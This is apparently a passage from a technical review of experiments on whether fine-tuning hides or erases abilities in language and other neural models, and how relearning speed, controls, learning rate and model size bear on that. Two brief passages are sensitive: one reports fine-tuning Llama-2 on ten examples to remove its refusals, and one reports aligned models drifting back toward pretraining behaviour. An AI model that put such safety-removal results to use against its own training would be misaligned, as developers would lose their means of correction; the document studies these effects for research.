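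The idea comes from research on human memory. In 1885 Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, as Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lost but not erased*. Neural networks show the same effect. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks learned ten tasks in turn, practising the old ones again at each stage, and needed steadily less retraining with each repetition. Retraining the same copy of a model twice will therefore produce a faster return the second time, so every run should start from a fresh copy.

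The first few retraining steps matter most. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on single facts that it had partly forgotten and tested it after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates. The advantage over a control peaked at about two updates and had almost disappeared by 16. Someone who first tested after 50 updates would have found no advantage.

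### Reverse fine-tuning and wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, ran this kind of test on small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled some with Tracr, a library that turns a short program, such as one that counts the letter "a", directly into a transformer's weights. They trained the others, with about three million weights each, on strings from an artificial grammar. The opening tokens of each string named one of five tasks, such as counting a given letter.

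The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count "b". In some of the training strings they planted a shortcut by making "b" occur exactly once more than "a". A model that could already count "a" could get the right answer on these strings by adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper. When "b" had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that had the shortcut, and its accuracy at counting "a" collapsed.

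They looked for the wrapper by pruning, or setting some of the weights to zero. They used the gradient to estimate how much removing each neuron would reduce the error on counting "a", then removed the neurons with the highest estimates. In models fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of "a", while accuracy on the new task fell. Deleting a few neurons is unlikely to teach a model to count, so this is good evidence that the old computation was intact. The evidence would have been stronger if they had pruned a never-trained control in the same way, because they chose the neurons using correct answers to the old task.

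They also trained probes, linear classifiers that predict the number of "a"s from the model's activations after each of its six blocks. The probes usually did about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the original one. They did clearly worse only when "b" had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates.

In the last step, reverse fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues retrained the models to count "a" again. They used a lower learning rate than in the fine-tuning, so that a return of the ability would be harder to explain as new learning. As a control, they pretrained a model to count "b" and then trained it to count "a".

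Models that had often seen "b" in pretraining were doing well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen it needed about 3,000. The control needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and got there only with the larger learning rate. The saving is therefore about 33% for the models that had rarely seen "b" and 78% to 98% for the others. The second range is probably too high, because it compares the point at which a model started to do well with the point at which the control became perfect.

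Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the ability on purpose by training models to give the number of "b"s when asked for the number of "a"s. The old ability returned about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning. In another variant, they pretrained a model on three tokens that all meant "count" and fine-tuned it using only one of them. If "b" had been common in pretraining, the model still counted "a" perfectly when the prompt used either of the other two tokens.

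### A check on children's stories

To test a more realistic case, Jain and colleagues pretrained models of 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with instructions that could ask for features such as a twist. The researchers then fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing twists. The first removed all stories with twists from the training data. The second also added requests for a twist to stories that had none. The third replaced requests for foreshadowing with requests for a twist. Finally, they retrained every model on stories with twists. The control was a model pretrained on stories without twists.

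The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, according to a GPT-3.5 classifier, for the models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

| Fine-tuning | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed, with false requests for a twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed, with foreshadowing relabelled as a twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
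| Never-trained control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fairest comparison is between the second row and the control, because both start at 12%. The fine-tuned model leads after 30 and 300 steps, and the control has caught up by 3,000. The figures are noisy, since nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth and each may therefore rest on only 16 stories. In that case, 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five. The prediction error on stories with twists is a finer measure, and it also favors the fine-tuned models, where it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

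Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Their results support this for low learning rates and for new tasks that an old ability helps to solve. In the compiled models, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without the shortcut did change which letters the models attended to. None of the tasks involved demonstrations, so the experiments don't show whether fine-tuning also puts a wrapper around few-shot ability.

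### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether knowledge survived rather than how quickly it returned. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people (Task 0), and afterwards about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

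Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1, and later rose to about 20%. To see whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues copied the model at many points in its training, retrained each copy for one pass through half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1 still recovered to 96%.

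The retraining and test halves asked about different facts. A model that had lost an invented person's birthday could hardly work it out from the birthdays of others, so the retraining must have restored access to stored facts. The design therefore substitutes for a never-trained control, which would have scored close to zero. The fall in accuracy was measured on the first token of the answer, and the recovery on the whole answer. This difference doesn't exaggerate the recovery, because a whole answer is harder to get right. On whole answers, the model scored 11% on Task 0 after Task 1.

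The experiment gives little evidence of how quickly recovery happens. Zheng and colleagues count 120,000 questions for the 20,000 people of Task 1, and at that rate half of Task 0 comes to about 300,000 questions. That is a lot of retraining to reverse the effect of 150 training steps, and they didn't report how soon the recovery began.

They call the lost part "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The weight changes fit this description. During the first 150 steps of Task 1, the weights moved within nearly the same space as during Task 0, and the researchers conclude that these steps mainly undid the earlier training. Later steps moved the weights in a very different space, especially in the lowest layers. The sudden collapse resembles the one in Palit and colleagues' experiments, where a shift shared by all the old facts hid them without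 removing them.

Reversing the early change worked much less well than retraining. When Zheng and colleagues subtracted part of the weight change from early in Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 rose from 11% to 31% at best, and accuracy on Task 1 fell from almost 100% to 96%. Freezing the lowest seven layers throughout Task 1 preserved an accuracy of 44% on Task 0, and mixing 20% of the old data into the training preserved 77%. Judging by the subtraction alone would have greatly underestimated what the model had kept.

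### How fast is a model that never had the ability?

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) compares models never trained on a skill with models that had lost it. The models play chess, write molecules as strings of characters, or write ordinary web text.

In chess, the skill was to reply legally to a check. Marosi and Antal made a never-trained model by leaving replies to check out of the training loss, so the model read these moves but was never corrected on them. Other models learned the skill normally and then had it removed in one of four ways. Two of these were to stop training on replies to check for either 8 million or 64 million tokens. The other two were unlearning methods, one that trains the model to do worse on these replies and one that pushes the activations at those positions in a random direction. In each comparison,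 the models were about equally good at predicting all other moves.

All the models then trained on replies to check until they gave legal replies a total probability of 0.6. Marosi and Antal started timing the never-trained model when it reached the starting score of the model that had once had the skill, as in the second calculation in the invented example. The never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the models that had once had the skill. With only 10% of the replies available for training, never-trained models reached the target in 5 of 13 cases. The other models reached it in 51 of 52 cases, but in 26 of those 51 they were already at the target when the replies returned to the training data.

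The ratio was 4 to 11 for the molecules but only 0.8 to 2.7 for subject-verb agreement in web text, and in the lowest case the never-trained model was faster. Removal had worked less well for agreement. The models still chose the right verb form with a probability of 0.61 to 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for models that had never trained on agreement. Marosi and Antal found that the advantage depended on how far the removal had lowered the skill. Most of the agreement skill these models kept already showed in their scores.

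Plantinga and colleagues studied a more complete loss. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who lose their first language after adoption abroad. After one model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%. The German part of the model scored 25.4% on shuffled input, so it was using almost no information from the real audio.

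The researchers continued the French training until the models had converged, then retrained them on German. Models previously trained on German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than models trained on English before French, so almost all of the saving came from the earlier German training rather than from having learned any earlier language. When the researchers exchanged layers between models with and without earlier German training, the saving shrank most when they exchanged the lowest layers, which process sounds before the model recognises them as speech units.

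This saving is statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 12.3% to 16.2%, but small, since the models still had to repeat about 86% of the work. They seem to have kept low-level sound features that help with learning German, not a hidden ability to understand it. A fine-tuned language model might likewise lose most of its few-shot ability but keep its induction heads, and so relearn few-shot tasks a little faster.

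Zhou's experiment separates memory of a fact from familiarity with its parts. The model was trained on some facts with the correct answer and others with a wrong answer. For a third group, it saw the people and the possible answers but never the link between them. After training on about 3,000 new facts, the model relearned the correctly taught facts faster than the unlinked ones. The facts taught with wrong answers had no advantage over the unlinked ones, so practice at answering that kind of question could not explain the saving. The saving was about 18% compared with facts the model had never seen.

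The model had not completely forgotten these facts, since the correct answers still scored slightly higher for the first group. Zhou tried to erase this difference with a higher learning rate and wrong answers, but this worked only when it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer predict ordinary text. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted statistically for the difference.

The table puts the results on one scale.

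| Lost ability | Source | Control's training ÷ training after the loss | Relearning saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to check in chess | Marosi and Antal | 5 to 20 | 80% to 95% |
| Closing rings in molecular strings | Marosi and Antal | 4 to 11 | 75% to 91% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Marosi and Antal | 0.8 to 2.7 | −25% to 63% |
| Counting "a", when "b" was rare in pretraining | Jain and colleagues | 1.5 | 33% |
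| Invented facts | Zhou | 1.2 | 18% |
| A first language | Plantinga and colleagues | 1.2 | 14% |

The savings range from zero to almost 100%, and the studies differ in their target scores, how thoroughly the models lost the ability and how long the models trained on something else. A saving of 50% therefore has meaning only in comparison with the savings of an intact model and a never-trained one in the same set-up.

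### Ways to misread a fast return

Retraining can teach an ability for the first time. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it obey every request, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals written by the original model, and the rate rose to about 99%. They take this as a sign that the model's safety training had survived. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model that had never learned to refuse might also pick it up from ten examples. Without testing such a model for comparison, we can't tell whether the ability returned or was newly learned.

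Testing on new items doesn't solve this problem, because a newly taught skill can generalize to new items just as a recovered one does. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a small pretrained model on few-shot sequences about some subjects, and the model learned to handle few-shot sequences about held-out subjects.

A better safeguard is to retrain on data that can't teach the ability. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row and found that accuracy on a task could fall to zero and then rebound while the model trained on other tasks. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models drilled repeatedly on the same mathematics solutions lost mathematical ability in later training and regained it after brief training on chat replies from non-mathematical sources. In the chess experiments, some models had unlearned replies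 to check by being trained to do worse on them. They recovered within 12 steps of training that left those replies out. Their score, which measures how strongly a model prefers legal replies to ones that leave the king in check, rose to between 0.81 and 0.91. Never-trained models gained less than 0.03 from the same steps.

The retraining set can also contain test material. Zhou avoided this by writing five separate families of sentence templates, so that a fact never appeared in the same wording in retraining and testing. Marosi and Antal checked for overlap afterward in their test of how models relearn the programming language Rust, and found that 55 of the 290 test documents had also appeared in the training data. Accuracy on the other 235 was within a percentage point of accuracy on the full set, so the overlap hardly mattered. Overlap between tasks is harder to spot. Two collections of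 film reviews are separate datasets but the same task, and retraining on one would restore performance on the other regardless of what had happened to few-shot ability in general.

Finally, an investigator can mistake a general advantage for a memory of the ability. The chess models that had never trained on replies to check learned them with less than 1% of the tokens an untrained model needed, because they had already learned most of what they needed from the rest of chess. The control therefore has to be as good as the fine-tuned model at everything except the ability being tested.

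Marosi and Antal also tested their chess models on a permuted rule, which scrambled the replies to check according to a fixed code and was just as hard for an untrained model to learn. The never-trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so their advantage was specific to the real rule and not a general ability to learn fast. When no never-trained control exists, an investigator can use the same method by retraining one copy of the fine-tuned model on the lost task and another on a scrambled version. If both copies learn equally fast, the speed doesn't show whether any of the lost ability remains. If the model learns the real task much faster, it has kept something that helps with that task, although the chess result shows that this could be related knowledge instead of the lost ability.

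The choice of which training steps to count can also change the result. Marosi and Antal trained the chess models for 50 steps before bringing back the replies to check, so that the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, could settle. If those steps count, the never-trained models needed 3.1% to 7.5% of an untrained model's tokens instead of 0.10% to 0.78%. A ratio between two models is meaningful only if the investigator counts both models' steps the same way.

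A slow return can have causes other than erasure, such as a learning rate that is too low or a fine-tuned model that has become slower at learning anything. Teaching both models an unrelated new rule would show whether the fine-tuned one is generally slower. The score before retraining is a poor guide to how quickly the ability will return. Among models that scored close to the never-trained level, Marosi and Antal found that the score correctly predicted which of two models would need more retraining only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

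### Retrain on some tasks and test few-shot ability on others

No published study seems to have run this test on few-shot ability, by retraining a fine-tuned model on some tasks, testing its few-shot learning on others and comparing its rate of improvement with that of a never-trained control. The closest results are mixed. Few-shot training on one task weakened few-shot learning on others in experiments by Lee and colleagues, but symbol tuning improved it on tasks outside the training data. Retraining on few-shot prompts could therefore hide the ability's return or produce a gain that looks like a return.

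New learning can also be narrow. Marosi and Antal took a chess model trained only on games without a check and trained it further on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. The total probability the model gave to legal replies rose from 0.57 to 0.90 for knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. So if practice on some tasks quickly restores others that have little in common with them, a shared cause such as a shifted task prior is a more natural explanation than new learning.

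To run the test, the investigator sorts the tasks into two groups without splitting any kind of task between them, so all sentiment datasets, for example, go in the same group. The investigator then retrains separate copies of the fine-tuned model on different data and measures the matched-minus-swapped gap on the second group.

| Retraining data | If fine-tuning shifted the task prior | If it damaged the reading of demonstrations |
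|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text with no worked examples | The gap should return within a few steps | The gap should return slowly, if at all |
| Solved items from the first group, without demonstrations | The gap should return, because the model stops expecting the fine-tuned task | Scores on the first group should rise, but not the gap on the second |
| Few-shot prompts from the first group, with arbitrary labels | The gap should return fast | The gap may also return, at about the never-trained control's speed |

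These predictions follow from the explanations of why the ability was lost, and nobody has tested them. Retraining on ordinary text gives the clearest evidence, because a few steps of it can teach a model very little about using demonstrations. Retraining on few-shot prompts is the most likely to bring the ability back, but also the most likely to teach it again, so its results depend most on the control.

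That control is hard to obtain because a language model acquires few-shot ability during pretraining along with nearly everything else, so a model without it is usually worse in other ways too. For small models, researchers could copy Marosi and Antal's method and leave the answers in few-shot passages out of the training error. For a larger model, they could take a copy saved early in pretraining, before few-shot ability appeared, and give it the same fine-tuning and retraining. The early copy would have learned less about everything, so the comparison would exaggerate the fine-tuned model's saving. A small saving against this control would therefore be good evidence of erasure, but a large one would need support from the copy retrained on ordinary text.

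The measurements must also be precise enough to show when the ability returns. With 480 episodes, the margin of error on He and Hu's gaps was about 0.07, so a model could reach a target only slightly above the starting gap by chance. The investigator should set the target well above the starting gap, repeat the retraining with several random seeds, and report any model that never reaches the target as needing at least the full number of steps.

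## Allow for the length of fine-tuning and the size of the model

Fine-tuning can first hide an ability and later erase it, so a test result applies only to the model tested, at that point in its training. How soon the ability disappears depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and may also depend on the model's size.

### A grammar with half its rules removed

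Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly which rules a model had learned and which ones its fine-tuning left out. The grammar starts from one symbol and replaces it with a pair, then replaces each symbol in the pair with another pair, and so on for four rounds, which gives a sequence of 16 symbols. Each symbol has one of 24 values, and in the main experiment each value has six pairs that can replace it. These pairs are synonyms, because they stand for the same symbol one level up. The grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences, too many to memorise, so the model has to learn the rules.

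The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences built from the other three, for up to ten million steps. This training included no penalty for using a deleted pair.

At each checkpoint, they had the model write 8,192 sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The share started at one half, as expected with three of six rules deleted, and soon fell to near zero. In every run, the rules at the bottom of the hierarchy disappeared first and the rule at the top disappeared last.

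To test whether the model still understood the deleted rules, they replaced one pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations for the two versions. A model that treats the pairs as synonyms has almost the same activations for both. They also gave the model contexts full of deleted rules and measured how well it predicted a next token that followed from a kept rule. The activations stayed nearly identical, and the predictions nearly optimal, long after the model had stopped writing deleted rules. The activations diverged and the predictions worsened only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time. The prediction test is the closest the study comes to few-shot learning, because the model has to use its context.

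### Why the two losses take different amounts of time

Luo and colleagues attribute the early loss to a steady gradient and the late loss to noise. At the start of fine-tuning, every batch pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, towards the kept rules and away from the deleted ones. Once the output has adapted, this shared push fades, but each batch is a random sample, so its update still moves the weights slightly, in a direction that varies from batch to batch.

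The size of these movements depends on the optimizer. Adam, the one they used, rescales its updates so that each step moves a weight by about the learning rate η, however small the gradient is. If all the steps go the same way, a weight has moved about ηt after t steps. If the direction is random, the steps mostly cancel and the weight has moved about η√t. After 10,000 steps, that is 10,000η in one case and 100η in the other. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance d is therefore

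t = d/η with a steady gradient, and t = (d/η)² with noise.

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before the output changes and quadruples the number before the representations are damaged. In this invented example, at a learning rate of 0.0001, the deleted rules disappear from the output after 1,000 steps and their representations fail after 100,000.

| Learning rate | Output suppressed after | Representations lost after | Ratio |
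|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 500 steps | 25,000 steps | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 100 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 steps | 400,000 steps | 200 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 steps | 10,000,000 steps | 1,000 |

Training for 50,000 steps would hide few-shot ability at a learning rate of 0.0001 and erase it at 0.0002. Accuracy would be near zero in both models.

Luo and colleagues tested the prediction at three learning rates η: 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The output curves coincided when plotted against t × η, and the representation curves coincided when plotted against t × η². The curves no longer matched when they swapped the two scalings. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew in proportion to √t late in training, as it would in a random walk.

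The steady gradient could still be partly responsible for the damage, since ordinary training never quite stops lowering the probability of the deleted rules. To check, the researchers changed the training loss so that it ignored any token whose score was already 8 units below the top one, which makes it about 3,000 times less probable. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but its representations decayed along the same curve as before. This is strong evidence that continued suppression of the rules does not cause the later damage.

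Their account of the early loss is less complete. After a given token, the original grammar allows six partners with a probability of about 1/6 each, and the reduced one allows three with about 1/3 each. Deleting rules higher up changes each probability less, because those rules affect the next token through many possible paths. The calculation predicts that the time to suppress a rule at level ℓ grows as 3^(ℓ/2), so the top rule should take about five times as long as the bottom one, and the measured curves fit this. But the calculation assumes that the model's features stay fixed and only the way it reads them changes. When the researchers trained a version of the network that met a similar condition, it matched the real one only for the bottom rules and lagged behind for the rest. They leave open why the calculation fits at higher levels.

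### Weight decay and a pull towards the starting weights

Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the grammar experiments, this fraction was the learning rate η times the decay strength λ, so decay alone would bring the weights close to zero in on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

Weight decay did not change how fast the deleted rules disappeared from the output, because they disappeared long before the decay had much effect. It did make the representations disappear sooner when 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time the noise took to erase them, but otherwise it made little difference.

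Lowering the learning rate therefore delays the damage by less than the square law implies if the developer also uses weight decay. In the invented example with λ = 0.1, noise and decay would each take about 100,000 steps to do their damage at a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.00001, noise would take ten million steps, but decay only one million.

Luo and colleagues also tried the opposite, pulling each weight a fraction η × λ of the way back to its pretrained value at every step. Suppression was as fast as before, so it needs only a small change in the weights. A strong enough pull kept the representations of the deleted rules intact for the whole run, and a weak one delayed their loss. A developer could use this pull to preserve old abilities, but it wouldn't stop fine-tuning from suppressing them.

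### What the tests would find at each stage

Luo and colleagues ran versions of two of the tests described earlier on the grammar model. In one, they changed the prompt. They gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, in which each rule had a 50% chance of being a deleted one, and let it write the second half. Nearly every rule inside the second half was a kept one, whereas deleted rules should have appeared there if context could revive them.

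The model could nevertheless parse the first half. A valid sequence needs a top rule that joins its two halves, and in the large majority of cases the model wrote a second half that fitted, even when the first half contained deleted rules. Much later in training, it often wrote second halves that did not fit, but almost only after first halves with deleted rules. A test that checked only whether the old rules came back would have recorded the same failure at both stages, although the model could parse those rules only at the earlier stage.

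The researchers also tested retraining. They took copies of the model from many points in the fine-tuning, trained each again on the full grammar, and counted the steps until the share of deleted rules in its output reached 0.45. Copies from after suppression but before the damage relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. The last copy relearned only the top rule faster than such a network. The bottom rules were an exception from the start, because a new network learns them in very few steps, while a fine-tuned one has to undo their suppression first.

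Relearning time began to rise while the representations were still intact. Longer fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to reverse that entire drop. Slower relearning from a later checkpoint therefore doesn't prove that erasure has begun. The comparison also comes from a single run, and a randomly initialised network is a weak control.

### A model that stops writing French

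Luo and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of this test on natural language. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before 100 steps. To test whether the model could still process French, they compared its activations on normal sentences and on the same sentences with the middle words shuffled, which should differ if the model can process the language. For French, the difference began to shrink after about 100 steps.

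Until then, a French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped the model hardly more than it helped one that had never seen French.

The researchers then retrained copies of the model, saved at four points during fine-tuning, on bilingual text. One control was a model pretrained only on English, so it had never been trained on French.

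| English-only steps before retraining | Return of French |
|---|---|
| 100 | Almost immediate, to the level of the original bilingual model |
| 1,000 or more | Much slower, and almost as slow as in the model that had never seen French |

The model's French went from hidden to nearly erased somewhere between step 100 and step 1,000, judging by how much retraining it needed to recover the ability. The training data did not change. This is the clearest example in any of these studies of one model moving from suppression to erasure. A test of its French output would have given the same result at both steps.

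The change came quickly. Each step used 64 passages of 512 tokens, so 100 steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pretraining. Weight decay can't be the main cause, because at the settings used its effect would take about 170,000 steps, and models without it showed the same trend. The order of events was the same when the researchers kept French and dropped English, and when they used English and Turkish, which have very different grammars. However, they fine-tuned each model only once per language, and they tested the two scaling laws for the learning rate only on the grammar. Noise plausibly caused the damage in the bilingual model, but this is unconfirmed.

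There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on about two billion tokens of Python code, rewritten to use a single style of indentation or a single way of inserting values into text. They report a similar result, in which the models stopped producing the other styles without losing the representations of them, but only in limited cases. Indentation style is also a superficial habit, very different from the ability to infer a task from examples.

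These experiments are also limited because they only removed something from the data. When the researchers instead replaced one level of the grammar with newly drawn rules, the model's predictions at first became about as poor as they had been in pretraining before it learned the replaced rules and those above them. It then relearned the levels one after another. Fine-tuning on a new task usually both removes something from the data and adds something new.

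### How other studies see the learning rate

Palit and colleagues also found a fast loss that hides old material and a slow one that destroys it, but they explain the slow loss differently. In their associative memory, the stored state of each old fact drifts along the gradient, not randomly, towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. The learning rate only rescales time in their equations, so halving it should make the slow loss take twice as long, whereas Luo and colleagues predict four times as long.

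Both mechanisms could operate in a large model, and nobody seems to have compared them there. An investigator could compare them by repeating the fine-tuning at two learning rates and measuring how many fine-tuning steps it takes at each rate before brief retraining stops restoring the ability.

In the transformer trained on biographies, Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size. The step at which recall of old facts was lowest varied by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was nearly the same each time. Comparing two fine-tuned models at the same step can therefore set one at its low point against another that has begun to recover. It is better to match them by accuracy on the new task, provided that they learned the same amount of new material. With fewer new facts, the low point came later in learning. Higher learning rates also made the temporary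 loss deeper, so a larger drop in accuracy after aggressive fine-tuning is not in itself a sign of erasure.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models with six million weights on English until they reached a fixed prediction error, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to the same error. Lower learning rates in fine-tuning did less damage to the models' English, but below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing the damage further.

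The noise account would predict that a model needing A/η steps at learning rate η to learn the new task accumulates a random movement of about η√(A/η), or √(Aη). Cutting the learning rate to a quarter should therefore halve the noise, but no learning rate can remove the change that the new task itself requires. However, Marek and colleagues measured only the prediction error on English, which rises whether a model's English is hidden or erased.

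An investigator who has every checkpoint from the fine-tuning can run the tests at several of them. Most will have only the final model and perhaps the training recipe. The learning rate, weight decay, number of steps and number of tokens give a rough idea of how far the slow loss of representations may have gone. The distance between the base and fine-tuned weights may also help, since it followed the same scaling as that loss in the grammar model. Jiang and colleagues found that this distance predicted performance poorly, as one would expect if a small change in the weights is enough to hide an ability. Whether it predicts erasure in large models is untested.

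### Do larger models lose less?

Size might matter because a model can store only a limited amount. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with six million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight. Even when they penalised it for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish under the same penalty without losing English. Among models that had reached the same prediction error in pretraining, the larger ones forgot less.

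Unless a model has spare capacity, it has to overwrite old material to learn new material. Luo and colleagues' bilingual transformer had been trained on about 96 tokens per weight, several times the 7 to 20 that Marek and colleagues give as the most efficient use of computing power. A larger model with more spare capacity might have kept its French for longer.

The best-known evidence on size comes from Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, mostly from image models. They trained pretrained models to classify five kinds of image and then five others. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first five while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Size had no clear benefit for models trained from random weights instead of pretrained ones.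 In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best combined accuracy on the two rose with size.

These results concern tasks that the models learned in fine-tuning. Few-shot ability comes from pretraining, and Ramasesh and colleagues found much larger losses in what models learned then. The table shows accuracy on the pretraining task, sorting images into thousands of categories, before and after fine-tuning on either pictures of everyday objects and animals or house numbers. ViT models are transformers for images, and ResNets are an older design.

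| Model | Weights | Before fine-tuning | After objects and animals | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-xS | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| ViT-S | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| ViT-B | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet26 | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| ResNet200 | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

After fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers, the largest transformer kept 63% of its accuracy and the smallest kept 3%. Size did not help the ResNets much, and it made less difference when the new pictures resembled the old ones.

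Several later studies of language models also find that larger ones lose less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits formulas that predict forgetting from the size of the model, the number of fine-tuning tokens and the share of pretraining text mixed into them. Small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Mixing in even 1% of pretraining text reduced forgetting. Large models lost a smaller share of their progress, but because they take much more computation to pretrain, that share still represented more hours of computing.

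The amount of fine-tuning per weight explains part of this pattern. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the smallest, the prediction error on old text rose by up to 3.1 nats, so the average probability of the right token fell to about 1/22 of what it had been. In the largest, the error rose by 0.10 nats, so that probability fell by about 10%. But the large models had seen far fewer fine-tuning tokens per weight, and with more tokens they forgot too. The paper concludes that forgetting in large models is "deferred rather than absent". To match the smallest model's exposure per weight after 40 million tokens, the largest would need about three billion.

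Duration matters here for the same reason it does with the two speeds of forgetting. A large model that looks undamaged after a fixed amount of training may just be at an earlier stage. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes a related result from an earlier study, in which longer training removed the advantage of larger networks. Its own experiments suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features while it learns.

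Some studies find no benefit from larger size. *RL's Razor* (2025) applied the same supervised fine-tuning to models of several sizes. Larger models started out better, but no model reached high accuracy on a set of science questions without losing a substantial part of its earlier ability. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models into small, medium and large and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although small models did forget more about how to handle citations. Its groups mix model families, so differences between families could hide an effect of size. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models with one to seven billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more.

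Some of the disagreement probably comes from how studies match their models. If every model gets the same number of tokens, larger ones tend to appear to forget less, partly because they are at an earlier stage of training. *RL's Razor* instead measures what each model has lost by the time it has learned the new task, and finds that the larger models' advantage disappears. Width and depth may matter separately. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier findings that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of weights, and *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width has a surprisingly large effect.

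Hardly any of this work measured few-shot ability. In the nearest comparison, by Jiang and colleagues, whether the larger or smaller Llama 2 chat model lost more depended on the fine-tuning data. With five demonstrations, the larger model lost fewer points than the smaller one after fine-tuning on classification tasks (4.90 against 19.60) but more after fine-tuning on generation tasks (12.18 against 9.48).

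### Is the loss easier to reverse in larger models?

A larger model's few-shot performance could fall as much as a small one's even if the larger model keeps more of the underlying ability. Most studies of scale can't show whether this happens, because they measure how much performance falls and don't try to restore it.

The closest test is *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which further trained models that had already been aligned, meaning fine-tuned to follow their developer's rules. The models tended to move back towards their pretraining behaviour, and did so more strongly when they were larger or had more pretraining data. The proposed reason is that there is far more pretraining text than alignment data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the pattern as larger models losing the aligned behaviour faster at first and then more slowly.

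If the same tendency applies to few-shot ability, which also comes from pretraining, a larger model should regain it after less retraining. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments measured how models lost what alignment had taught them, not how they recovered something it had suppressed. A larger model may also learn any behaviour in fewer steps, so each size needs its own never-trained control.

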